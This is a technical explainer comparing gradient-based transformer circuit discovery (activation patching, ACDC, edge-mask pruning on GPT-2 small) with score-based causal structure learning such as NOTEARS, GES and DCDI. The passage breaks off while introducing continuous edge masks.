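# Gradient-based circuit discovery compared with score-based causal structure learning

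## Circuits, patching and causal graphs

Circuit discovery is a branch of interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks work internally. It tries to find the small part of a network's computation that produces a given behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Causal structure learning, also called causal discovery, is an older subject in statistics and machine learning. It tries to infer from measurements of several variables which ones cause which, and represents the result as a graph with arrows from cause to effect.

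Circuit discovery and causal structure learning both produce a sparse graph, and researchers in both fields use gradients (the slope of one quantity with respect to another) to avoid testing candidate edges or graphs one at a time. Is finding a circuit with gradients the same kind of search as learning a causal graph from data? And what do researchers lose when they use gradients instead of real interventions on the network? The answers depend on what an edge is in each field and what counts as an intervention.

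### The transformer as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. It does this through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model and the one usually studied in this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

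The description that turns this into a convenient graph comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. All components share a running total, the residual stream, which is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A head or MLP reads from the stream through a linear map, does its computation and adds the result back in. So for any component j:

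input to j = embedding + sum of the outputs of all components before j

Each term in that sum is an edge. The edge from i to j is the output of i as it enters the input of j. Because components only add to the stream, a head in layer 2 feeds a head in layer 9 as directly as it feeds one in layer 3. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that many works draw these long-range edges for this reason, although the software computes only the running total. However, a normalisation step rescales the stream before each component receives it, so the effect of one term depends somewhat on the size of the others.

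Computation runs only forward through the layers, so the computational graph is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that every edge has a direction and no path returns to its starting point. The number of edges depends partly on how the researcher defines the graph. With the heads, MLPs, embedding and logits as nodes, GPT-2 small has about 11,600 edges. If each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, which determine where it attends and what it copies, the count rises to about 32,500, close to the 32,000 that Conmy and colleagues give. An even finer graph would have separate nodes for each token position.

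A circuit is a subset of these edges that reproduces a chosen behaviour when the other edges are corrupted.

### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

Indirect object identification is the behaviour that circuit researchers study most often. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that carries out something close to this procedure. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

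Their main metric was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and model but reports an accuracy of 79.7%, probably because it counts an answer as correct only when the right name has a higher logit than every other token, not just the other name.

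Activation patching needs two prompts. The post *Attribution Patching: Activation Patching at Industrial Scale* uses this pair:

- clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" (answer: Mary)
- corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to" (answer: John)

One word differs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the researcher stores the activations, meaning the outputs of the internal components. The corrupted run supplies a baseline. In the patched run the model again receives the corrupted prompt, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its stored clean value and lets everything downstream recompute. The effect of the patch is the share of the lost logit difference that comes back:

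effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

where LD is always the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose the clean run gives +3.5 and the corrupted run −3.5. A patch that lifts the corrupted run to +2.1 then has an effect of 5.6/7, or 0.8. An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it restored the clean answer in full.

In the post, applying this to the residual stream at each layer and position had an effect at the second occurrence of the subject's name in the early layers. The effect moved to the last position around layers 7 and 8, the layers where Wang and colleagues had found the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. The result shows where information about the repeated name travels, but not what the model computes with it. It also doesn't reveal what the two prompts have in common. The components that establish that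 the sentence needs a name have nearly the same activations in both runs, so patching them changes little.

Patching an edge from i to j is a narrower version of the same operation. The researcher replaces the output of i only in the input to j, and every other component still receives the original. ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, patches edges one at a time, working from the output back towards the input, and removes those where patching makes little difference.

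The result of a patch can depend on its direction. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") tests whether the behaviour breaks without the clean ones. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that the two are not symmetric. In a toy case from Wang and colleagues, a model has two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Restoring one circuit brings the answer back but corrupting one changes nothing, so the same circuit appears important under denoising and irrelevant under noising. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. The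 definition of a circuit given above uses noising, since it corrupts whatever lies outside the circuit, so a circuit can pass the test even if it leaves out redundant parts.

The importance that patching assigns to a component also depends on which two inputs are contrasted. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a key word, as in the pair above, with adding random noise to that word's embedding. On the indirect-object task, the two methods identified different sets of heads. On a factual-recall task in the larger GPT-2 XL, the peak effect among the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend the swap, though they acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is tentative.

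Each exact patch requires a separate forward pass, so testing every edge of GPT-2 small takes about 32,000 passes for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of each patch by multiplying the gradient of the metric by the change in the activation. It computes these estimates for all activations with two forward passes and one backward pass. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to every edge.

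### Causal graphs and the data behind them

On the other side of the comparison the basic object is the structural equation model, or structural causal model. Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, define it as one assignment for each variable:

V_i := f_i(parents of V_i, ε_i)

The parents of a variable are its direct causes. The function f_i is the mechanism that sets its value, and ε_i is noise that represents everything the model leaves out. The noise terms are independent of one another. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, which most methods assume is acyclic. In the linear case every f_i is a weighted sum, so the graph can be written as a matrix of weights, where a zero means there is no edge.

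Such a system produces observational data when left alone. Interventional data come from a system in which an experimenter has fixed some variable, replacing its assignment with a constant and removing every arrow that points into it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. The weather therefore has a different distribution when a low reading is observed than when it is imposed.

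Interventions would settle many causal questions, but Hasan, Hossain and Gani (2023) point out in *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* that randomised trials are often too expensive or unethical, so much of the field works from observations alone. Observations alone can leave the causal graph ambiguous. For example, if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X and Z are independent once Y is known. The same holds if Y causes both X and Z. A method therefore can't distinguish these two graphs by testing for independence, however much data there is, and needs a further assumption to choose between them.

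Hasan and colleagues describe two long-established families of methods. Constraint-based methods test for conditional independence and keep the graphs that fit the results. The PC algorithm, one of the oldest, starts with every pair of variables connected and removes edges based on the tests. Score-based methods score each candidate graph on its fit to the data, usually with a penalty for complexity, and search for the graph with the best score. NOTEARS, published in 2018, is also score-based but replaces the search over discrete graphs with continuous optimisation.

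A patch fixes a variable at a chosen value, cuts it off from its own causes and lets its effects follow, just as an intervention does in a structural equation model. But while a causal-discovery researcher usually has data and no graph, a circuit researcher has the complete graph from the start, including the direction of every arrow, and can intervene on any part of it exactly and as often as computing resources allow. The circuit researcher doesn't know which arrows matter for one behaviour. The network also has no noise in the usual sense. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear structural equation model to a network's activations and notes that, because those activations are deterministic, whatever the equations leave unexplained is the error of the linear approximation.

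Yin and colleagues also compare existing circuit methods to the constraint-based family, because both examine edges separately and keep the strong ones. The comparison describes the procedure fairly, but the tests are less alike, because an independence test checks for association in existing data, while patching changes the system and measures the effect on the output. Methods that optimise one number for a whole set of edges are closer in form to the score-based family.

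The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation is the rate at which the metric would change if someone moved that activation slightly and let everything downstream respond. In causal terms, it describes the effect of an infinitesimal intervention. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides interpretability methods into observation-based and intervention-based ones and classes gradient inspection as observation-based because it leaves the network unaltered, which is misleading from a causal perspective. Attribution patching uses the gradient to extrapolate linearly across the full difference between the corrupted and clean values, so its estimate is wrong if the network's response is nonlinear over that range.

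### Two meanings of faithfulness

Both fields use the word "faithfulness", but with unrelated meanings. In circuit research it measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. Wang and colleagues wrote it as |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference, M is the model and C is the circuit with everything outside it knocked out. Their circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, which gives the often-quoted figure of 87%.

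In causal discovery, faithfulness is the assumption that variables in the data are independent only where the causal graph implies they are. Constraint-based methods rely on it, because without it a missing association does not show that an edge is missing. Hasan and colleagues list cases where it fails, including two paths with equal and opposite effects, and systems in which some variables are deterministic functions of others. A transformer is deterministic throughout, and its backup heads also come close to the case of opposing paths, because other heads compensate for nearly all of the direct loss from removing a name mover.

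A high faithfulness score does not solve this problem. Wang and colleagues built a deliberately naive circuit that left out the backup heads. It was about as faithful as their full circuit, but when they knocked components out of both the circuit and the model, it differed from the model much more than the full circuit did. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) adds that a faithful circuit can combine several distinct mechanisms, each operating on different examples in the same dataset.

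## How NOTEARS learns a causal graph by continuous optimisation

Two variables can form three acyclic graphs: an arrow in one direction, an arrow in the other, or no arrow. Three variables can form 25, four can form 543, and ten can form about 4 × 10^18. The count grows faster than exponentially, so a score-based method can't find the best graph by trying them all when there are more than a handful of variables. The problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to be both exact and fast on every dataset. In 2018, exact solvers could handle only a few dozen variables.

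### Greedy equivalence search

The classical way round this is to build the graph one edge at a time. Greedy equivalence search (GES), which David Chickering introduced in the early 2000s, starts with no edges and repeatedly adds whichever edge improves the score most. Once no addition helps, it removes edges by the same rule. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the log-likelihood of the data minus (log n)/2 for each parameter, where n is the number of samples. In a linear model with one weight per edge and 1,000 samples, a new edge has to raise the log-likelihood by about 3.5 to improve the score.

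GES moves between equivalence classes, which are sets of graphs that imply the same independences. Where the data can't determine an edge's direction, GES leaves the edge undirected. With unlimited data, and under assumptions that include faithfulness in the causal sense, it finds the best-scoring class, but this isn't guaranteed with a finite sample. A fast implementation scales to thousands of variables. GES struggles when a variable has many parents, because the number of parent sets to consider grows very quickly.

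### One matrix for the whole graph

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, turned the search over graphs into a minimisation over real numbers. Their method, NOTEARS, uses the linear structural equation model and collects its weights in a d × d weighted adjacency matrix W, where d is the number of variables and w_ij is the strength of the arrow from variable i to variable j:

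V_j = Σ_i w_ij V_i + ε_j

The score to minimise is

F(W) = (1/2n) × (sum of squared prediction errors) + λ × (sum of all |w_ij|)

The first term is the error in predicting each variable from its parents using the weights, summed over all variables and samples. The second is an L1 penalty, which pushes weak weights to exactly zero and serves roughly the same purpose as BIC's penalty on the number of parameters.

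Minimising F alone would not produce a causal graph. If W were the identity matrix, every variable would predict itself perfectly. Forbidding self-prediction doesn't solve the problem, because correlated variables help predict each other. Suppose X has variance 1 and Y = X + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. The best weight for predicting Y from X is 1, which leaves an error variance of 1. The best weight for predicting X from Y is 0.5, which leaves 0.5. Using both weights gives a total error of 1.5, lower than any acyclic graph can achieve, but the graph then has arrows in both directions. An acyclic graph can contain only one of the two arrows, so the acyclicity constraint forces a choice of direction.

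### A smooth test for cycles

Older methods enforced acyclicity by checking for cycles each time they added an edge. Zheng and colleagues replaced the check with an equation, h(W) = 0, where

h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d

Here W∘W is W with every entry squared, exp is the matrix exponential, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries.

To see why this detects cycles, take a simpler matrix B with a 1 for each arrow and a 0 elsewhere. The i-th diagonal entry of B^k counts the walks of k steps that follow the arrows from variable i back to itself. An acyclic graph has no such walks, so every power of B has zeros on its diagonal, whereas any cycle puts a positive number on the diagonal of some power. The exponential adds the powers together:

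exp(B) = I + B + B²/2! + B³/3! + …

The identity matrix I contributes d to the trace, so subtracting d leaves a count of closed walks in which each walk of length k has weight 1/k!. Without this weighting, the counts can exceed a computer's numerical precision even for small graphs. Squaring the entries of W extends the argument to matrices with real entries, because the squares can't be negative and so one cycle can't cancel another. As a result, h is zero exactly when the graph is acyclic, and otherwise grows with the number of cycles and the strength of the arrows in them. Its gradient, exp(W∘W)ᵀ ∘ 2W, is simple, and any standard optimiser can use it. The time needed to compute the exponential grows with the cube of d.

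For two variables the formula is short enough to work out by hand. Let a be the weight of X → Y and b the weight of Y → X. Then W∘W has a² and b² off the diagonal and zeros on it, and its square is a²b² times the identity. Odd powers add nothing to the trace, and the even ones sum to

h = 2cosh(ab) − 2

The hyperbolic cosine equals 1 only at zero, so h is zero only when a or b is zero. At the two-way solution above, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, h is about 0.26. The acyclic graphs are the points on the two axes of the (a, b) plane. This cross-shaped set is not convex, because the point halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has both arrows. A gradient method can therefore stop at a solution that is the best only in its neighbourhood.

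The constraint is redundant if we already know an order in which causes come before effects. If the variables are numbered in that order, every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one, so W is strictly triangular, with non-zero entries only above the diagonal. Multiplying such a matrix by itself moves the non-zero entries further from the diagonal, so every power of it has a zero diagonal and h is zero whatever the weights are. The problem then splits into separate convex sparse regressions, one for each variable on those before it. The difficulty that h introduces therefore comes entirely from not knowing the order, and in a transformer the layers fix that order in advance.

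### Solving for the weights

NOTEARS handles the constraint with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique that replaces one constrained problem with a series of unconstrained ones. Each round minimises

F(W) + αh(W) + (ρ/2)h(W)²

where α and ρ set the price of a cycle. After each round the algorithm adds ρh(W) to α. If h has not fallen by a set proportion, it also raises ρ and repeats the minimisation. It stops when h drops below a small tolerance such as 10⁻⁸, usually within ten rounds. Every entry of W can change at every step, whereas GES commits to one edge at a time. The whole program takes about 50 lines of Python.

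The last step sets every weight smaller than 0.3 in absolute value to zero. Zheng and colleagues did this to remove weak edges that reflect only chance correlations in the sample, and to delete the tiny weights that still complete a cycle when the optimiser stops. They described 0.3 as reasonable but suboptimal and left a better rule to later work.

### The original experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested NOTEARS mainly on simulated data, where the true graph is known. They drew random graphs with 10, 20, 50 and 100 variables, some with edges placed uniformly at random and others scale-free, with a few highly connected hubs. They gave each edge a weight between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value and generated either 20 or 1,000 samples. The noise was Gaussian, exponential or Gumbel, with the same variance for every variable.

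The main measure was structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edge additions, deletions and reversals that separate the recovered graph from the true one. The PC algorithm and LiNGAM, a method for non-Gaussian noise, did so much worse than the fast version of GES that Zheng and colleagues reported only GES for comparison. GES was very competitive with NOTEARS on sparse graphs with about two edges per variable. On scale-free graphs with four edges per variable, GES did worse, and NOTEARS had a clear lead that widened as the graphs grew. The scoring even favoured GES in one respect, because it counted GES's undirected edges as correct wherever the true graph had a directed edge.

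A second experiment compared the scores NOTEARS reached with the lowest possible scores, which the exact solver GOBNILP can find on graphs of 10 variables. With 1,000 samples, about 20 edges and no L1 penalty, the minimum was 4.97 and NOTEARS reached 5.02. On graphs with about 40 edges and a penalty of λ = 0.5, the minimum was 18.29. NOTEARS reached 18.69 before the threshold and 29.91 after it, so nearly all of the gap came from deleting weights rather than from the optimiser. With only 20 samples, about 20 edges and no penalty, the minimum was 3.85, while the true weights scored 5.11. The best-scoring graph was fitting noise, so a better optimiser would not have helped recover the true graph.

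The one test on real data used 7,466 measurements of 11 proteins and phospholipids in human immune cells, for which biologists have an accepted network of 20 edges. The NOTEARS graph had 16 edges and the graph from the fast version of GES had 17. Both had an SHD of 22, which is worse than the 20 that a graph with no edges would have scored. The evidence for NOTEARS therefore came from the simulations, which made it important to know what the simulated data had in common.

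### Why the solution is never exactly acyclic

The first major mathematical criticism of NOTEARS came from Wei, Gao and Yu (2020). In *DAGs with No Fears*, they proved that NOTEARS cannot satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions unless the unconstrained minimum is already acyclic. These conditions, which normally hold at the solution of a constrained problem, require the gradients of the score F and the constraint h to balance, so that ∇F + α∇h = 0 for some multiplier α.

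The two-variable case shows why. The slope of h with respect to b is 2a·sinh(ab), which is zero whenever b is zero. But at b = 0 the score still improves as b grows, since Y helps to predict X, and h has no slope there to offset the improvement. Raising α shrinks b roughly in proportion to 1/α, but no finite α brings it to zero. The same thing happens in larger graphs. The slope of h with respect to w_ij is proportional to w_ij times the weight of the return walks from j to i, and in an acyclic graph one of those two factors is always zero, so the slope is zero too. This explains why the weights remained slightly cyclic even with ρ as high as 10¹⁶, as users of the algorithm had observed.

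Wei and colleagues proposed using absolute values instead of squares. For two variables, the constraint becomes 2cosh(√|ab|) − 2, which is close to |ab| when b is small. Its slope at b = 0 is |a| instead of zero, so a sufficiently large multiplier holds b at exactly zero. They proved that every local minimum of this version satisfies the KKT conditions, and that if F is convex, every point that satisfies them is a local minimum. In the graph, the conditions require that the missing edges together break every cycle and that each of them is necessary for doing so.

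The corrected formulation did not by itself produce more accurate graphs than the best existing methods. Accuracy improved with a local search derived from the KKT conditions, which forbids edges to break cycles, restores those that did not need to be forbidden, and tries reversing others. Run on the output of other algorithms, this search typically cut the SHD by half or more, and combined with NOTEARS it gave the best accuracy in the tests. NOTEARS is still useful despite the flaw in its theory, because thresholding removes the leftover cycles. But the local search that improved its results changes edges one by one, the kind of search the continuous formulation was supposed to replace.

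### A change of units can reverse the arrow

In the example above, Y = X + noise, with variance 1 for both X and the noise. The acyclic graph X → Y leaves X unexplained, at a cost of 1, and leaves an error of 1 in Y. The total is 2. The graph Y → X leaves Y unexplained, at a cost of 2, and leaves an error of 0.5 in X, for a total of 2.5. Least squares picks the true direction. (These figures leave out the L1 penalty and the factor of 1/2.)

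Doubling the unit used to measure Y halves every value. The causal relation stays the same, but the variance of Y falls from 2 to 0.5 and its error given X falls from 1 to 0.25. The error in X given Y stays at 0.5.

| Data | Loss for X → Y | Loss for Y → X | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 2 | 2.5 | X → Y (true) |
| Y halved | 1.25 | 1.0 | Y → X (false) |
| Both scaled to variance 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |

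For any two correlated variables, the difference between the losses has the same sign as the difference between the variances, so the least-squares loss is always lower for the arrow from the variable with the smaller variance to the one with the larger. The effect of the 0.3 threshold also depends on units. Dividing the original Y by four reduces the true weight to 0.25, so NOTEARS would delete the edge.

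Reisach and colleagues (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed how much this affects the published results. In a typical simulation, each variable inherits variation from its parents and adds its own noise, so variance tends to rise along the causal order. They defined varsortability as the proportion of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It averaged more than 0.94 in the simulations used to test NOTEARS and similar methods. They also tested a trivial baseline, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and fits a sparse regression of each one on those before it. It needs no acyclicity constraint because the sorting supplies the order. Sortnregress matched the continuous methods on the usual simulated data. When Reisach and colleagues standardised the data so that every variable had a variance of 1, the continuous methods failed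 to recover the true graph or even its equivalence class.

Outside simulations, the variance of a measurement often depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, such as metres or centimetres, and there is no reason to expect the variance to follow the causal order. The good benchmark results could therefore be weak evidence of how well NOTEARS works on real data.

### The reply, and a harder problem

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, accepted the two-variable result and the failures on standardised data, but argued that high varsortability was the wrong explanation. In their three-variable counterexample, A has variance 0.5, B is half of A plus noise of variance 1, and C is A plus half of B plus noise of variance 0.5. The variances are 0.5, about 1.13 and about 1.53, so they increase in causal order. Yet the true graph has a loss of 2, and reversing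 the arrow between B and C lowers it to about 1.92. In 100 simulations with a million samples each, both NOTEARS and an exhaustive search using the same score returned the wrong graph every time. Ng and colleagues also proved that such cases are not isolated coincidences, and that least squares can pick the true graph even when the variances follow the causal order poorly.

Their alternative explanation was the noise ratio, the largest noise variance divided by the smallest. An earlier theorem guarantees that, given enough data, the true graph has the best least-squares score if this ratio is below 1 + ξ/d, where ξ is the gap in score between the true graph and the next best. Equal noise variances, as in the original experiments, always meet this condition. Standardisation usually violates it, because it divides each noise variance by a different number. For random graphs with 50 variables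 and degree 4, standardisation raised the ratio from 1 to about 2,079 on average. In the unit-change example, the ratio rises from 1 to 4.

Ng and colleagues' explanation is better because it covers the three-variable case. For someone with real data, though, both explanations have much the same practical implication. Least squares can infer direction only by assuming that the noise terms have similar variances in the units used, and one cannot tell from the data whether they do.

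One way to drop the assumption of equal noise variances is to estimate a separate variance for each variable. GOLEM, a 2020 method by Ng and colleagues, maximises a likelihood instead of minimising squared error and treats acyclicity as a soft penalty. One version assumes equal noise variances and the other does not. With unequal variances, the score for two variables depends on the product of the error variances instead of their sum. In the running example, the product is 1 × 1 for X → Y and 2 × 0.5 for Y → X, so the two directions tie. After Y is halved, the product is 0.25 in both directions. The choice of units no longer affects the comparison, but the score also favours neither direction. With Gaussian noise, a tie is the correct answer because observations alone identify only the equivalence class.

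In larger graphs the class is informative, but the continuous methods had a different problem. On sparse graphs of 50 variables with a million samples, a noise ratio of only 2 and a varsortability of 0.97, GOLEM without the equal-variance assumption had an average SHD of 120. The PC algorithm had 1.6 and the fast version of GES had 0.6, while an empty graph would have had 50. Starting GOLEM from GES's solution brought its results close to those of PC and GES. The score was therefore adequate, and gradient descent from an all-zero matrix most likely stopped in a poor local solution.

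Later refinements of the optimiser didn't remove the problem. DAGMA, a 2022 method, replaces the matrix exponential with a log-determinant, which gives stronger gradients near acyclic graphs and improved results under equal variances. Ng and colleagues tested DAGMA, NOTEARS and two other methods using the unequal-variance likelihood. At a noise ratio of 16, all four had an SHD above 70 even with a million samples, compared with 5 or 6 for PC and GES.

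Ng and colleagues also questioned the threshold and the penalty. A threshold of 0.3 works well when the smallest true weight is 0.5, as in the standard simulations, but using it there effectively gives the method prior knowledge. When they generated graphs with weights a quarter or half as large and had plenty of data, the same threshold deleted true edges. The L1 penalty also introduces bias because it shrinks strong weights along with weak ones. Penalties that level off for large weights gave lower errors in most of their settings, especially on dense graphs.

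### Learning masks from interventions

Interventional data can show the direction of an arrow when observational data can't. Suppose an experimenter sets Y at random, with mean 2 and variance 1, and records X. If X causes Y, then X keeps its usual mean of 0. The reverse model, which predicted X as half of Y before the intervention, now predicts a mean of 1 and fits badly. Halving the units of Y doubles the weight and leaves the prediction at 1, so changing the units doesn't improve the reverse model's fit.

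DCDI builds this test into a continuous method. Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data*, gave each variable a neural network that predicts its distribution from the other variables. A binary mask decides which of the other variables the network receives as input. The score to maximise is

Σ_k E[log-likelihood of the data in experiment k] − λ × (number of edges)

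A variable's network has to be the same in every experiment that doesn't target that variable. A graph with a false arrow usually can't meet this requirement without losing likelihood, as in the example of X and Y.

A yes-or-no mask has no gradient, so DCDI learns the probability of each edge. Each probability is σ(θ_ij), where θ_ij is a free parameter and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. At every training step, DCDI draws a mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities and uses it to compute the likelihood. For the backward pass, it uses the gradient of a smooth approximation to the draw, a technique called the straight-through Gumbel estimator. The NOTEARS constraint applies to the matrix of probabilities, and in practice the probabilities move towards 0 or 1 during training. The sparsity term is the expected number of edges, so it doesn't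 penalise strong connections more than weak ones, as the L1 penalty on W does.

Brouillard and colleagues proved that the graph with the highest score belongs to the correct interventional equivalence class, the set of graphs that the available experiments can't distinguish. If there is a separate experiment on every variable, that class contains only the true graph. The theorem assumes unlimited data, sufficiently flexible networks, no hidden common causes and a version of causal faithfulness, which the least-squares theory behind NOTEARS did not require. It also applies only to the exact maximum, which gradient descent may not find. A second theorem extends the result to experiments whose targets are unknown. In that case, DCDI also learns another set of masks that indicate which variables each experiment changed.

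In simulations with 20 variables and 10,000 samples, DCDI was competitive on sparse graphs and the most accurate method on graphs with about 80 edges, for both linear and nonlinear mechanisms. GIES, an extension of GES to interventional data, often did best when the true system was linear with Gaussian noise, as it assumes. On the protein data, DCDI performed about as well as existing methods.

### Larger graphs and later work

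DCDI computes a matrix exponential at every gradient step, and Brouillard and colleagues ran it on graphs of up to 100 variables. Geneticists can now switch off hundreds of genes one by one and measure thousands of others. *Large-Scale Differentiable Causal Discovery of Factor Graphs* (Lopez, Hütter and colleagues, 2022) introduced DCD-FG, which reaches that scale by requiring variables to influence one another only through a small number m of intermediate factors, perhaps 20. These factors might correspond to groups of genes that act together. The graph over the variables is acyclic exactly when the graph over the factors is, so the method can check the much smaller graph. The computation needed for an approximate check grows in proportion to m × d, compared with d³ for the original constraint. On single-cell data with hundreds of genetic interventions, DCD-FG predicted the effects of held-out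 interventions better than the methods it was compared with. However, it assumes that many variables share the same parents and children.

In *Interpretable, multi-dimensional Evaluation Framework for Causal Discovery from observational i.i.d. Data*, Velev and Lessmann (2024) compared seven families of methods on nonlinear data that don't meet the usual conditions for identifying the graph. They used 15,360 simulated datasets for each method. The best results came from methods that first estimate a causal order and from amortised methods, which train a network on many example datasets to output a graph directly. This supports Ng and colleagues' more cautious view of continuous optimisation without interventional data.

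The relaxation is still in use. *MetaCaDI* (2025) learns from several environments with unknown interventions and, like DCDI, replaces the yes-or-no choice of intervention targets with a Gumbel-Softmax distribution that gradients can adjust. It has no intervention-free dataset for comparison, so it compares the values its fitted model predicts with and without an intervention. In circuit research, Yin and colleagues (2026) fit a linear structural equation model, as NOTEARS does, but to activations whose causal order is already known.

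## Stating circuit discovery as a search over edge masks

A circuit researcher starts with a graph that has too many edges and must choose which ones to keep. The graph for GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, which gives 2^32,000 possible subsets. Even if the circuit must have exactly 68 edges, there are about 10^210 ways to choose them. That is too many to test, so every method needs a way to rule out most subsets without testing them.

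### The objective

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the problem as a constrained minimisation. Let G be the set of all edges and C the subset to keep. The network runs on a clean prompt, but every edge outside C carries its value from the matched corrupted prompt. The aim is to choose C so as to

minimise the average of D(full model's output ‖ circuit's output)

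subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c

The average is over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, |C| is the number of edges in C, and c is the target sparsity. With c = 0.998, a circuit in GPT-2 small can have at most 64 edges. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical.

Without the sparsity constraint, keeping every edge is a trivial solution, because the full model reproduces its own output perfectly. In NOTEARS, the acyclicity constraint excludes a similar trivial solution, in which every variable predicts itself.

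Other formulations trade size against accuracy differently. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes the goal as finding a minimal subgraph for a given task and metric. A third formulation minimises the divergence plus a fixed penalty for each edge in the circuit.

The choice of D also matters. Removing edges can raise the logit difference as well as lower it, so a search that maximises the difference can produce a circuit that does the task better than the full model. Conmy and colleagues saw it reach 5.0 in one such run on the indirect-object task, well above the full model's value. KL divergence penalises any departure from the model's output, and they found it the most robust choice across tasks.

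### ACDC removes edges one at a time

ACDC searches the subsets directly. It works as follows:

1. Start with H, the current subgraph, equal to the full graph. Sort the components from the output back to the input.
2. Take the next component v in that order, and go through the edges that enter it.
3. For each edge, remove it temporarily, run the model, and measure how much the KL divergence from the full model has increased.
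4. If the increase is below a threshold τ, make the removal permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.

Each test takes one forward pass over the prompts. Working backwards helps because a component that has lost all its outgoing edges can no longer affect the output. Removing any edge into it then has an effect of exactly zero, so that edge is removed too.

The threshold τ limits how much each removal can increase the divergence. Each test compares the new subgraph with the current one, so if ACDC removes m edges, the final divergence can be as high as mτ. In practice it is much smaller. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a small model that completes Python documentation and has 1,377 edges. At τ = 0.095, ACDC kept 34 edges and the final divergence was 1.2, compared with a bound of about 128. At τ = 0.005, it kept 258 edges and the final divergence was 0.33.

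ACDC visits each edge only once, so it can keep an edge that later becomes useless. Suppose it keeps the edge from w to v and then removes every edge into w. Now w outputs its corrupted value, so the edge to v carries the same value whether or not it is in the circuit. In their main indirect-object experiment, Conmy and colleagues therefore deleted all edges not on a path from the input, which left the computation unchanged.

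### The Greater-Than result

The best-known result from ACDC concerns prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found a circuit for this behaviour by hand, using corrupted prompts in which the starting year ends in 01. ACDC selected 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the manual circuit, and they covered all five of its component types.

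ACDC found about a quarter of the 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction of the manual circuit. It is hard to say how much the missing edges matter, because the reconstruction connects every member of one group of components to every member of the next, and Conmy and colleagues warn that circuits found by hand probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

The result also depends on the settings. The 68-edge run used a threshold of 0.01585 and the task's own metric, the probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones, instead of KL divergence. To compare methods across many thresholds, Conmy and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect recovery of the manual circuit and 0.5 for guessing. On Greater-Than, ACDC scored 0.853 with KL divergence but only 0.461 with the task metric. They drew the curve pessimistically between the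 thresholds they had tried, which lowers the area somewhat. Even so, the 68-edge circuit came from one favourable threshold on a metric that performed poorly across thresholds.

On the indirect-object task, ACDC never recovered the negative heads, which push the model towards the wrong name, when it used the logit difference, because removing a head that harms performance improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also included several heads absent from the manual circuit.

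### From subsets to masks

To use gradients, a method has to replace the choice between keeping and removing an edge with something that can vary smoothly. Bhaskar and colleagues give each edge a mask z between 0 and 1. The input to component i becomes

input to i = Σ_j [ z_ji y_j + (1 − z_ji) ỹ_j ]

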